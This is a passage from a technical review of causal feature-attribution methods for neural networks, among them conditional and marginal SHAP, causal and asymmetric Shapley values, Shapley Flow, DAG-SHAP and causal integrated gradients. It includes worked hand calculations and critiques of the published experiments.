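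Accuracy in predicting the fuel economy of cars rose from 68.4% to 79.7% under heavy noise, but fell from 86.1% to 84.8% under light noise. On COMPAS, a fairness ratio where 1 means equal treatment improved from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native Americans but worsened from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asians. Kancheti and colleagues drew their ACE curves with the 2019 estimator, so the measured distances include its errors wherever the networks use ReLUs.

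*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) applies the definition to whole layers rather than neurons, to choose which layer of a controller to retrain after a fault. For each layer, the method compares the expected tracking error (the gap between the intended and actual motion) with and without a change to that layer's weights. It then updates the layer with the lowest ACE, since changing that layer reduces the error most.

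## What values the other inputs should take

To measure the average causal effect of one input neuron, Chattopadhyay and colleagues let the other inputs vary as they ordinarily do. The same issue arises in calculating Shapley values, where we switch inputs on one at a time. For each group S of inputs already switched on, we have to decide what the output would be if only the values in S were known.

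Most users meet this choice through SHAP, a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides the difference between f(x) and the average output among the inputs, and it averages over the inputs outside S. There are two ways to do this:

conditional average: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

marginal average: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose a network uses height and weight, and S contains only height. For a person 190 cm tall, both averages hold height at 190 cm. The conditional average uses only the weights of people of that height, while the marginal average uses the weights of everyone in the data.

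Lundberg and Lee's theory uses the conditional average. Because this is hard to estimate, their software approximated it with the marginal average, which is equal to it if the inputs are independent. The software took a sample of data, overwrote the inputs in S with the values from the case being explained, and averaged the model's outputs. In 2019 Aas, Jullum and Løland tried to improve on this by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

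The next table shows what x1 adds at (1, 1) in the test networks under both averages. A single coin sets both inputs, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

| | Average | x1 switched on first | x1 switched on last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | conditional | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| AND | marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| OR | conditional | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| OR | marginal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| XOR | conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
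| XOR | marginal | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The final scores agree because the two inputs are interchangeable, so the split must be equal. Sarpong and Commey write that the two averages give different Shapley values whenever the inputs are dependent. This claim is a little too strong, as the table shows, but the values usually differ when the network treats its inputs differently.

### The argument for the marginal average

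Janzing and colleagues use the simplest such network, f = x1, with x2 always equal to x1 and both values equally likely. At x1 = 1 the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1/2. The output doesn't depend on x2, but under the conditional average x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so x2 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added last. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 1/4, and x1 gets the other 1/4. Under the marginal average, x2 adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and x1 gets the whole 1/2.

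This looks impossible, since Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom. The explanation is that the axiom applies to the team game v, not to the network f. In the conditional game x2 is a useful player, because its value carries information about x1. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed that conditional Shapley values can credit an input the network never uses. Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument for why this is a mistake:

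1. The numbers that enter a program cause its output.
2. As in the X-ray example, each of these numbers is a separate variable from the real feature it copies.
3. To ask how much an input contributes to the output is to ask what happens to the output when someone sets that number.
4. Setting the number does not change any real feature, so the other inputs go on copying theirs and keep their ordinary joint distribution.

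It follows that

E[y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the marginal average. On this view SHAP's software computed the right quantity and its theory described the wrong one, so a better approximation of the conditional average is a step backwards. Janzing and colleagues note that the part of SHAP that explains decision trees has since changed to the marginal average.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) instead lets an intervention on one feature change the others. The resulting values equal marginal Shapley values if the inputs are related only through a common cause, but not if one input causes another.

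A critic can reject the step that equates an input's contribution with the effect of setting its value. Someone may instead want to know what they can learn about the output from the value of x2. For that purpose 1/4 is a sensible score, since x2 is exactly as informative as x1.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two averages on linear models, where they could write down a true attribution. If f is a weighted sum with weights αi, then

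f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σi αi (xi − E[Xi])

and they took each term as the true attribution of its input. They ran 1,000 trials with three correlated Gaussian inputs, one of which had a weight of 0, and repeated this with ten inputs, three of them with a weight of 0. They also used 10,299 records from smartphone motion sensors. In each of 1,000 trials they picked four of the 561 measurements at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. The marginal values came closer to the true attributions, and in the Gaussian trials they were most precise for inputs with a weight of 0.

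These tests were almost certain to come out as they did. In a linear model, adding input i to any group S changes the marginal average by αi (xi − E[Xi]). The marginal Shapley value therefore equals the "true" attribution by algebra, apart from sampling error. The experiments show how far conditional values differ from marginal ones in realistic data, but they can't show which of the two is right.

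### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the marginal average, which also applies to occlusion and Baseline Shapley, is that it feeds the network combinations of inputs unlike its training data. If the inputs are height and weight, for example, it may pair an adult's height with a baby's weight. The network was not trained to give sensible outputs for such combinations, but those outputs still affect the score.

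A hand calculation shows how much. Keep the single coin that sets both inputs, and suppose a network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Let it output c at (1, 0) and d at (0, 1), neither of which ever occurs. The marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are

x1: 1/4 + (c − d)/4

x2: 1/4 + (d − c)/4

With c = 1 and d = 0, the network is f = x1, and the scores are 1/2 and 0. With c = 10 and d = 0, the scores are 2.75 and −2.25. All these networks give the same output on every input in the data, and both conditional Shapley values are 1/4 for each of them.

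This is a defect if nobody will ever submit the unusual inputs, because the scores then partly describe behaviour that has no consequences. But if a loan applicant can change one entry on a form and leave the rest alone, the network's response to odd combinations matters, and the marginal average should include it.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that explanations which query inputs unlike the real data can miss a classifier's reliance on race or gender, even when it decides real cases by that attribute alone. An auditor therefore cannot treat a low marginal score for race as proof that a model ignores race.

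The conditional average avoids unrealistic inputs in principle, but it has to be estimated from data. If the inputs include age, income and blood pressure to several digits, no two people in the data may share the same values, so there is nobody to average over. Aas and colleagues either assume a distribution, such as the Gaussian, or give more weight to people whose values are close to those in S. Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder to estimate it. Each method makes its own assumptions, such as which values count as close, and the scores depend on them. The estimate also takes a lot of computation, because n inputs form 2ⁿ groups and each group needs its own conditional distribution. For linear models with Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues found that the slow part of the calculation does not depend on the person, so a program can do it once and reuse the result for everybody.

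### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that neither average is right in general, because marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data.

Their simulated example has three inputs with weights 1, 2 and 3, all with mean 0 and actual value 1. If the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional averages both give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If the last two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the marginal attributions stay the same, but the conditional ones, calculated by hand, are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the last two conditional attributions both approach 2.5, because the two inputs then carry the same information.

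Chen and colleagues saw the same result in health records of 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The marginal values for body mass index were zero, while the conditional values were nonzero and reduced the relative importance of the other inputs. They suggest this could help detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after a developer has removed the attribute. They admit that a plain correlation analysis could also find such correlates.

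For the model question, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The algebra again explains the result, as they partly acknowledge. The log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The test still fairly represents what a rejected applicant wants to know, provided the applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

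For the data question, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Their model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to 0 and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. If the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, the dropped gene's marginal value is 0, but its conditional value is not, because the two genes are correlated.

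This helps someone choosing genes to test in a laboratory. But conditional values also credit genes that are only correlated with one of the 40, so the genes they identify are candidate causes. Changing the model helped too. Chen and colleagues found that an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated genes together, spreads the credit by itself.

Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They argue that applying the Shapley value to features introduces mathematical properties that people would not expect of an explanation, and that the results do not fit established accounts of what people want from one. They advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each average has a clear interpretation once the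 user specifies the question. That answers the complaint about having two versions but not the one about what people expect, since few people who look at a SHAP chart know which question it answers.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise a problem with both averages. Take f = x1 + x2, where each input is independently 1 or 2, and x1 is 2 with probability p and x2 with probability q. At (2, 2) the Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q, so two inputs with the same value and the same role in f get different scores if p and q differ. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues accept this result, because a value further from its own average moves the output further from the average output. Their answer is convincing as long as the user wants to compare with the average output.

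### What it means for an input to be irrelevant

A large part of this dispute was about giving an unused input a score of 0. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several meanings of irrelevance and examine when they coincide. The next table applies their definitions to the network f = x1 with x2 always equal to x1. In the table, y is the network's output, and "setting" an input means setting the number that enters the network.

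| Kind of irrelevance | An input is irrelevant if | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | the function's value never changes with it | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | y is independent of it | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional statistical | y is independent of it given the other inputs | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best model predicts y equally well without it | irrelevant | irrelevant |
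| Causal | setting it does not change the distribution of y | relevant | irrelevant |

Only the functional and causal definitions distinguish x1, the input that the network uses, from its copy, x2. The statistical definitions treat the two inputs alike because they are identical in these data. Conditional Shapley values give x2 credit, even though it is irrelevant once x1 is known, because they also average over orders in which x2 is revealed before x1.

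Raskutti and colleagues prove that the definitions coincide under certain conditions. A randomly assigned input is causally irrelevant exactly when it is statistically independent of the outcome. If a smooth function determines the outcome exactly and no input is a function of the others, functional irrelevance and conditional statistical irrelevance also coincide. The two statistical definitions can differ even when the inputs are independent. For example, if y is the XOR of two independent fair coin flips, x1 and x2, then y is independent of x1 but depends on it once x2 is known.

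They also prove that an input with no causal effect in any group gets a causal Shapley value of 0. An input that does have effects can also get 0 if those effects cancel, as in the marginal row for XOR in the first table.

In simulations with 18 inputs, Raskutti and colleagues included pairs of near-duplicate inputs and used both members of each pair in the true function. A method that retrains the model without one input and measures the loss in accuracy gave little importance to any of these inputs, since the retrained model could use the other member of the pair. Integrated gradients gave high importance to both members. The retraining method tests whether a model could be accurate without the input, while integrated gradients describes the function as it stands, so neither result is an error.

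### From the model to the world

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions are associations. Their warning matters most when a user wants to learn about a real outcome, because neither average is enough for that.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two inputs. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes (Y = 1), but the patient has eaten breakfast. With C for the carbohydrates eaten and U for random noise,

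G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U

Diabetes has a probability of 0.15 and is independent of breakfast. If the reading is 130 and C is 30, the probability of diabetes is about 97% by Bayes' rule. If C is 60 instead, the probability is about 21%, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, although eating one does not prevent diabetes.

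Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and observing glucose makes these two independent causes dependent. The marginal average does not remove the problem, because an accurate model has to lower its prediction as C rises with G held fixed. A negative score for a large breakfast therefore describes the model correctly but is misleading about the patient.

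Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other variables, which they call the context, instead of observing them. They define the importance of X in the context S as

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and average it over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. To force glucose to a value is to cut its links to breakfast and diabetes. The forced value then reveals nothing about either, and C gets a score of 0. C still helps the doctor to interpret a measured G, but the credit for this goes to G. These interventions act on real variables, not on the numbers entering a program.

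In a second simulated example, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes under ordinary Shapley values but to raise it under the new ones. The method requires the user to know the causal graph and assume that it leaves out no common causes. It also does not suit images, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a user without a full causal graph can interpret an input's effect on a model's output as its effect in the world. They measure the average causal effect on the model's output of switching a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1. In a model trained to predict drownings from ice cream sales, this effect may well be positive even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

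They claim that the effect is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, under these conditions:

- The model reproduces the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs.
- The statistical independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

The last condition excludes the diabetes example, where glucose is an effect of the disease. The restriction to direct effects is also important. If smoking causes a disease only through tar deposits, and both smoking and tar are inputs, smoking gets an effect of 0.

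The claim is too strong in one direction, because a direct cause can have an average effect of 0, as a hand calculation with XOR shows. Let y be the XOR of x1 and x2, let x1 be a cause of x2, and let the pairs (x1, x2) = (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.32. No two of x1, x2 and y are independent, with or without knowledge of the third, so all the conditions hold. But x2 is 1 exactly half of the time, so the changes of +1 and −1 in y from switching x1 cancel on average. Under the conditions, a nonzero effect does indicate a direct cause, provided that the data contain the combinations that the method creates.

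In simulations without unobserved variables, Cheng and colleagues found that nonzero effects and direct causes agreed 93% to 99% of the time. With some variables hidden, agreement was still 84% to 99%, but they then counted an input as correct if it was a visible consequence of a hidden direct cause. By that standard, ice cream sales could count as a correct input for drownings because they are a consequence of hot weather, even though closing ice cream stalls would not prevent drownings. When the hidden causes had no visible cause or consequence among the inputs, agreement fell to between 69% and 86%.

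The condition that the model be exactly right is also hard to check. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance data to predict the cost of damage to a car. Both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects all came from direct causes of the cost. In the random forest, a severe accident, which was not a direct cause, had an effect of 0.17, nearly as large as the 0.19 for moderate damage to the car.

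## Attribution when inputs cause one another

Most of these methods assume that inputs don't cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for feedforward networks, and integrated gradients moves each input along its own straight line, regardless of what would change it in reality. But an applicant's expenses affect their cashflow, and one gene in a cell can switch on another. If a network takes the later variable as an input, we have to decide whether to credit the earlier one for its effect on the output through the later one.

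A chain of two inputs is enough to show the problem:

x2 = x1 + u

y = x2

Here u stands for everything that affects x2 apart from x1, and the network uses only x2. The case to explain has x1 = 2 and u = 1, so x2 and the output are both 3. In the baseline, everything is 0. For methods that use averages, let x1 and u be independent, each with an average of 0. All the attributions for this chain are hand calculations, not published results.

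Integrated gradients attributes all 3 units to x2 and none to x1. This correctly describes the network, because the output does not change when x1 changes and x2 is held fixed. But if somebody had set the real x1 to 0 instead of 2, x2 would have been 1 and so would the output. In that sense, x1 accounts for 2 of the 3 units, and only 1 originated in x2 itself.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

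Let X2(a) be the value that x2 takes when somebody sets x1 to a, and let b be the baseline value of x1. The average effects of changing x1 from b to a are then

total effect = E[f(a, X2(a))] − E[f(b, X2(b))]

direct effect = E[f(a, X2(b))] − E[f(b, X2(b))]

indirect effect = E[f(b, X2(a))] − E[f(b, X2(b))]

For the direct effect, the network receives the new x1 and the value x2 would have had without the change. For the indirect effect, it receives the original x1 and the value x2 takes after the change. On the chain, with a = 2 and b = 0, the total effect is 2, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 2.

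The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the network computes x1 · x2 instead, and u is 1. The total effect is 2 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 6, the direct effect is 2 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 2, and the indirect effect is 0 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 0. The remaining 4 is an interaction between the two routes, like the interactions that the Shapley value and integrated gradients split in different ways.

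Estimating these effects requires a model of the inputs as well as the network. One can fit a function that predicts x2 from x1 and keep each example's prediction error as its u. One then sets x1 to a, recomputes x2 with the same u, runs the network and averages the outputs. A partial dependence plot overwrites x1 in the data but leaves x2 alone, so it captures only a direct effect and is flat on the chain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' procedure for recurrent networks that take their own outputs as inputs captures a total effect, because the network generates the later inputs.

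*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 method by Reddy and colleagues that deals with direct, indirect and total effects during training instead of measuring them afterwards. Distinguishing these effects matters for a constraint that removes only the direct effect, like the one Kancheti and colleagues placed on race. If race influences another input, such as the number of recorded offences, the score can still depend on race through that input.

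Average effects also don't explain a single prediction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart attacks from body mass index and sleep. Suppose that on average each extra unit of body mass index adds 1 percentage point of risk and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. For a person with 5 extra units and 2 lost hours, the averages add up to 9 points, but the model's prediction may rise by 11 because the two factors reinforce each other. Dividing those 11 points between the factors requires a sharing rule.

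### Shapley values that follow the graph

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues (2020) keep the usual Shapley formula but change the value of a group S of inputs to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention changes the real features, so its effects travel to later inputs. The marginal average, by contrast, rests on the argument that setting a number in the program leaves the other inputs as they were. On the chain the two give:

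| Inputs switched on | Marginal average | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

In the causal version, x1 adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The input x2 adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.

The conditional average gives the same numbers here, but it would differ if the network used only x1. Conditioning would then give x2 credit for the information it carries about x1. Sun and colleagues call this causal reversal. Under do(x2 = 3), x1 keeps its ordinary average, so x2 gets no credit.

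Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values (2020) instead average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The chain has one such order, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets the remaining 1. If there are no hidden common causes, observing an input gives the same result as setting it when all its causes are already switched on. So, as Sun and colleagues note, the asymmetric values are the same with conditional averages as with interventions when the graph is known.

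Sun and colleagues object to the other order, in which x2 comes first, because x2 would not have had its actual value without x1. They argue that setting it to that value without x1 is therefore incoherent. I don't find this convincing, since every intervention overrides the usual causes, as with the flame on the gas grill. A better objection is that the 3 units x2 adds in that order include the 2 it inherited from x1, so 3 is a poor answer if we want to know where the output came from.

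Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the edges of the causal graph. Any cut that separates the sources from the output must carry the same total credit. If u has its own node, the edge from x1 to x2 carries 2, the edge from u to x2 carries 1, and the edge from x2 to the output carries 3. Each cut accounts for the whole output, but adding up the edges that leave x1 and x2 gives 5, because the 2 units x2 inherits from x1 are counted twice. If u has no node, the edge from x1 carries all 3. Sun and colleagues criticise the method for this because, in their account, it assumes that only inputs without causes contribute anything new. Adding u to the graph fixes the problem on the chain, but in practice someone has to estimate u.

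The do-Shapley values of Jung and colleagues (2022) use v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the real outcome instead of the network's output. If the real outcome equals x2, they match causal Shapley values on the chain. If the real outcome equals x1 and x2 is a noisy copy of x1 that the network uses, x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0.

| Method | Change | Requirement it gives up | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
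| Causal Shapley values | Interventions affect later inputs | Dummy | 1 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Causes always come first | Dummy and symmetry | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley Flow | Edges get the credit | Completeness across all inputs | 2 | 3 |
| do-Shapley values, if Y = x2 | The real outcome replaces the network's output | Completeness for the network's output | 1 | 2 |

"Dummy" here refers to the network. All four methods can give credit to an input that the network never reads.

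### Credit for what a variable adds

Dominik Janzing and colleagues proposed the intrinsic causal contribution to separate the effect a variable adds from the effect it passes on from its causes. Saha and colleagues explain it with a relay race. Runner A hands over the baton late, runner B hands it over even later, and runner C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay B added, found by comparing C's delay with what it would have been if B had only passed on A's delay. If A loses 2 minutes and B loses 1 more, B's contribution is 1 minute, even though B handed over the baton 3 minutes late.

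The formal definition covers a whole population. It first rewrites each input in terms of independent noise variables, one per input, by substituting the causal equations into one another. On the chain, x1 = U1 and x2 = U1 + U2. The contribution of input j, given that the noise variables in a group I are already known, is

φ(y | U_I and U_j) − φ(y | U_I)

where φ measures how much of the output those noise variables determine. Saha and colleagues use the variance of E[y | U_I] divided by the total variance of the output. If x1 has a variance of 4 and u a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 5, so x1 contributes 80% and x2 contributes 20%. Observing x2 would determine the output completely, but most of what x2 reveals came from x1.

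The contribution can depend on which noise variables are already known, so one has to average over the orders in which they become known. Averaging over all orders gives a Shapley version. Saha and colleagues also propose averaging only over orders with causes first, which can be done from ordinary data without recovering the noise, because once x1 is known, observing x2 is as informative as observing u. The Shapley version also needs the effect of knowing u without x1, which requires a model of how the noise produces the inputs.

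For that model they train a causal normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns independent noise into realistic inputs. The flow follows the causal graph, and each input must rise whenever its own noise variable rises. Two flows that fit the data equally well can then differ only in how they rescale each noise variable separately. Rescaling a variable does not change what knowing it reveals, so both flows give the same contributions. This guarantee assumes that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes.

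If the inputs are independent, the contributions reduce to a formula with Sobol indices, which engineers have long used to divide up a model's variance. The index S_T is the share of variance that comes from exactly the group T and not from any smaller group within it. An input's contribution is

Σ over groups T that contain j of S_T / |T|

so each group's members split its share equally. In the XOR network with two fair coins, neither input explains any variance alone and the pair explains all of it. Each input therefore gets 1/2, although its average causal effect is 0, since changes in opposite directions still create variance.

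Saha and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic data set, a car fuel economy data set and COMPAS. They kept each method's top-ranked inputs, set the rest to zero, and measured how much the network's output changed. A smaller change counted as a better explanation. The method's two versions scored 5.17 and 5.18 on COMPAS, compared with 5.48 for the best competitor. Both scored 2.52 on the fuel economy data, compared with 2.72 for the best competitor. Nearly all methods tied at 1.9 on the synthetic data.

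This is weak support for the causal part of the method. The test sets an input to zero without changing the other inputs it causes, so it shows which inputs the network uses directly, not where their variation came from. On the chain, it would favour ranking x2 first no matter how much of x2's variation came from x1. Saha and colleagues also count it as a success that a synthetic input W got almost no credit, since the outcome depends on W only through two other inputs. But if W causes those inputs, as x1 causes x2 in the chain, its contribution should be small only if W varies little or has little influence on them.

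### Interventions on single edges

Sun and colleagues published the DAG-SHAP method in June 2026. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows without loops. Causal Shapley values set an input for everything that depends on it, whereas DAG-SHAP sets the value that travels along one arrow. For instance, it can pass the actual x1 to the network while x2 still responds to a baseline x1. The arrows are the players in the Shapley formula, and an arrow into an input must come before the arrows out of it. An input's attribution is the sum over its outgoing arrows.

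The chain gives 2 and 1 again, as with asymmetric Shapley values. The two methods differ when the network reads both inputs. Take the product x1 · x2 with the same chain, where the output is 2 × 3 = 6, and keep x1 and u at 0 in the baseline. Asymmetric values switch on x1 first, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, and then x2, which adds 2. DAG-SHAP has three valid orders:

| Order of the arrows | x1 → x2 | x1 → output | x2 → output |
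|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → x2, x1 → output, x2 → output | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x1 → x2, x2 → output, x1 → output | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| x1 → output, x1 → x2, x2 → output | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The totals for x1 are 4, 6 and 4, which average 14/3, and x2 gets 4/3. The extra credit for x1 comes from the second order, in which its direct arrow takes effect after x2 has reached its full value. Sun and colleagues call this property externality and consider its absence the main fault of the asymmetric method.

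Their worked example is less persuasive. For max(x1, x2), with x2 = x1 + u and both x1 and u equal to 1, DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 to x1 and 1/2 to x2. They say x1 should get more because it also acts through x2. However, the calculation takes 0 as the output before any intervention but averages over random values of u afterwards. The attributions are 1 and 1 if u is 0 in every baseline term, and 1/2 and 1/2 if u is random throughout. The inputs tie either way, which makes sense because x1 and u each supply one unit of x2.

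They built a benchmark for their experiments by splitting every input with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculating asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and adding up the results. The synthetic data had four inputs, two of which caused the other two, and the outcome was x1 · x3 + x2 · x4. The real data were census records for predicting income and a survey of young men's wages. The table gives the average error against the benchmark when the model was a neural network.

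| | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. But when every copy has a single arrow, setting a copy is the same as setting its arrow, so the benchmark follows almost the same rule as DAG-SHAP. The experiment therefore confirms that the program computes what its definition requires, but can't show that the definition is better than the others.

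### Integrated gradients along the graph

Shapley methods become slow with hundreds of inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) presents a faster alternative that keeps the straight-line path of integrated gradients but splits each input's movement according to where it came from.

On the chain, as t goes from 0 to 1, x1 moves at a rate of 2 and x2 at a rate of 3. Ordinary integrated gradients multiplies the 3 by the gradient for x2, which is 1, and credits x2 with the result. The causal version first splits the 3 into the 2 that x2 inherits from x1 and the 1 that comes from u:

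x1: ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x2) · (∂x2/∂x1) · (dx1/dt) dt = 1 × 1 × 2 = 2

x2: ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x2) · (x2's own rate) dt = 1 × 1 = 1

In general, each input gets a direct term for its own change and an indirect term for the changes it causes in other inputs. The attributions still sum to the output difference. The derivative ∂x2/∂x1 comes from a surrogate model that predicts each input from its direct causes. Any change in an input that the surrogate doesn't predict counts as the input's own.

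The basic formula follows effects for only one step between inputs. If x2 determined a third input, x3, and the network read only x3, the basic formula would give all 3 units to x2 and none to x1. A second-order version restores the split of 2 and 1. Michiels and colleagues don't go beyond the second order, so a first cause three steps away from the input the network reads would again get nothing.

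They compared causal integrated gradients with effects calculated using do(). They generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 inputs and at most two steps from first cause to last effect, and trained a linear model on an outcome that depended on a fifth of the inputs. For each of 100 cases, the reference was the effect of setting an input to its actual value instead of its baseline value, given the values of the other root inputs (inputs with no causes in the graph). Among root inputs, the ranking by causal integrated gradients correlated almost perfectly with the ranking by effect. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, while integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. Causal integrated gradients took minutes to compute, while the Shapley methods took hours.

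Restricting the comparison to root inputs favours methods that pass credit from an input back to its causes. On the chain, the reference effect of x1 is 2, and that of x2 is 3 because forcing x2 from 0 to 3 changes the output by 3. Causal integrated gradients gives 2 and 1, which is correct for x1 but ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Ordinary integrated gradients gives 0 and 3, so it ranks them correctly despite the wrong value for x1. Michiels and colleagues report that their method also did best over all inputs. Causal Shapley values were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers sampled 4 orders instead of 10 for graphs with 464 or more inputs.

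The second test used simulated cells with about 2,400 genes. A network learned to predict how far each cell had developed, and the task was to find the transcription factors (genes whose products switch other genes on or off) that drove the development. Causal integrated gradients scored 97.8, the highest of the methods tested, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

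The method used the true regulatory graph, so it might simply have ranked genes near the top of the graph higher. To check this, Michiels and colleagues looked at six transitions between cell states, each with its own drivers. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right drivers significantly higher in all six. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT in the SHAP package, did so in two, and integrated gradients in none. The graph was the same for every cell, so it could not have produced these differences by itself.

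The third test used real blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, a signal that triggers defences against viruses. A network learned to tell exposed cells from the others using 6,941 genes. The graph came from OmniPath, a database of published regulatory links, and the rankings were judged against regulators that a separate program, SCENIC, had inferred from the data. Causal integrated gradients ranked the responding regulators higher than the other methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large.

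It did worse than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients at finding genes whose activity had changed. Depending on the cell type, 34% to 52% of its ten top-ranked genes had changed significantly, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators often change little themselves while causing large changes in their targets. That is plausible, but a method that ranked regulators highly whether or not they mattered would produce the same pattern. They checked for this in the simulated cells, where the graph was exactly right. Experiments that switch off the highest-ranked regulators would be better evidence.

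### When the graph is wrong

All these methods must be given a causal graph, or at least a causal order, which the data may not determine. Suppose x1 and u in the chain are normally distributed with equal variances. The same data then fit a graph in which x2 comes first and x1 = x2/2 + noise. Under that graph, x1 has no effect on x2, so causal integrated gradients gives x1 0 and x2 all 3 units. A hidden common cause of x1 and x2 would also justify 0 for x1. No amount of observational data on x1 and x2 alone can determine whether x1 should get 2 or 0, but an experiment that changes the real x1 could.

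To measure how much a wrong graph harms the results, Michiels and colleagues corrupted the graph of the simulated cells. The table shows the score for finding the driving genes after the links among those genes were changed.

| Share of links changed | Removed | Reversed | False links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

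False links do little harm, probably because the surrogate has no relationship to fit and sets their weight close to zero. Reversed links do the most harm, because the two genes are related and the surrogate attributes the effect to the wrong one. This suggests that users should include a link if they are unsure whether it exists, but that being unsure of its direction is a serious problem. False links may also do more harm when the two inputs share a hidden common cause, because the surrogate then has a relationship to fit.

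In another test on synthetic data, Michiels and colleagues left one of an input's two causes out of the graph. The typical error in the indirect effects was then 74% to 79%, compared with about 29% when the graph included both causes. Real systems can also break the rule against loops. The OmniPath graph contained feedback between genes, and the team had to delete 399 of its 12,136 links to remove it.

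### Credit for an input the network ignores

Even with a perfect graph, one can object that x1 gets credit although the network never reads it. This is a mistake for someone debugging the network, because correcting the x1 field in the file will not change the network's behavior. An auditor checking whether a program uses race directly also needs an attribution of 0 when it does not. Michiels and colleagues accept this objection and say that their method is not meant for finding a model's quirks.

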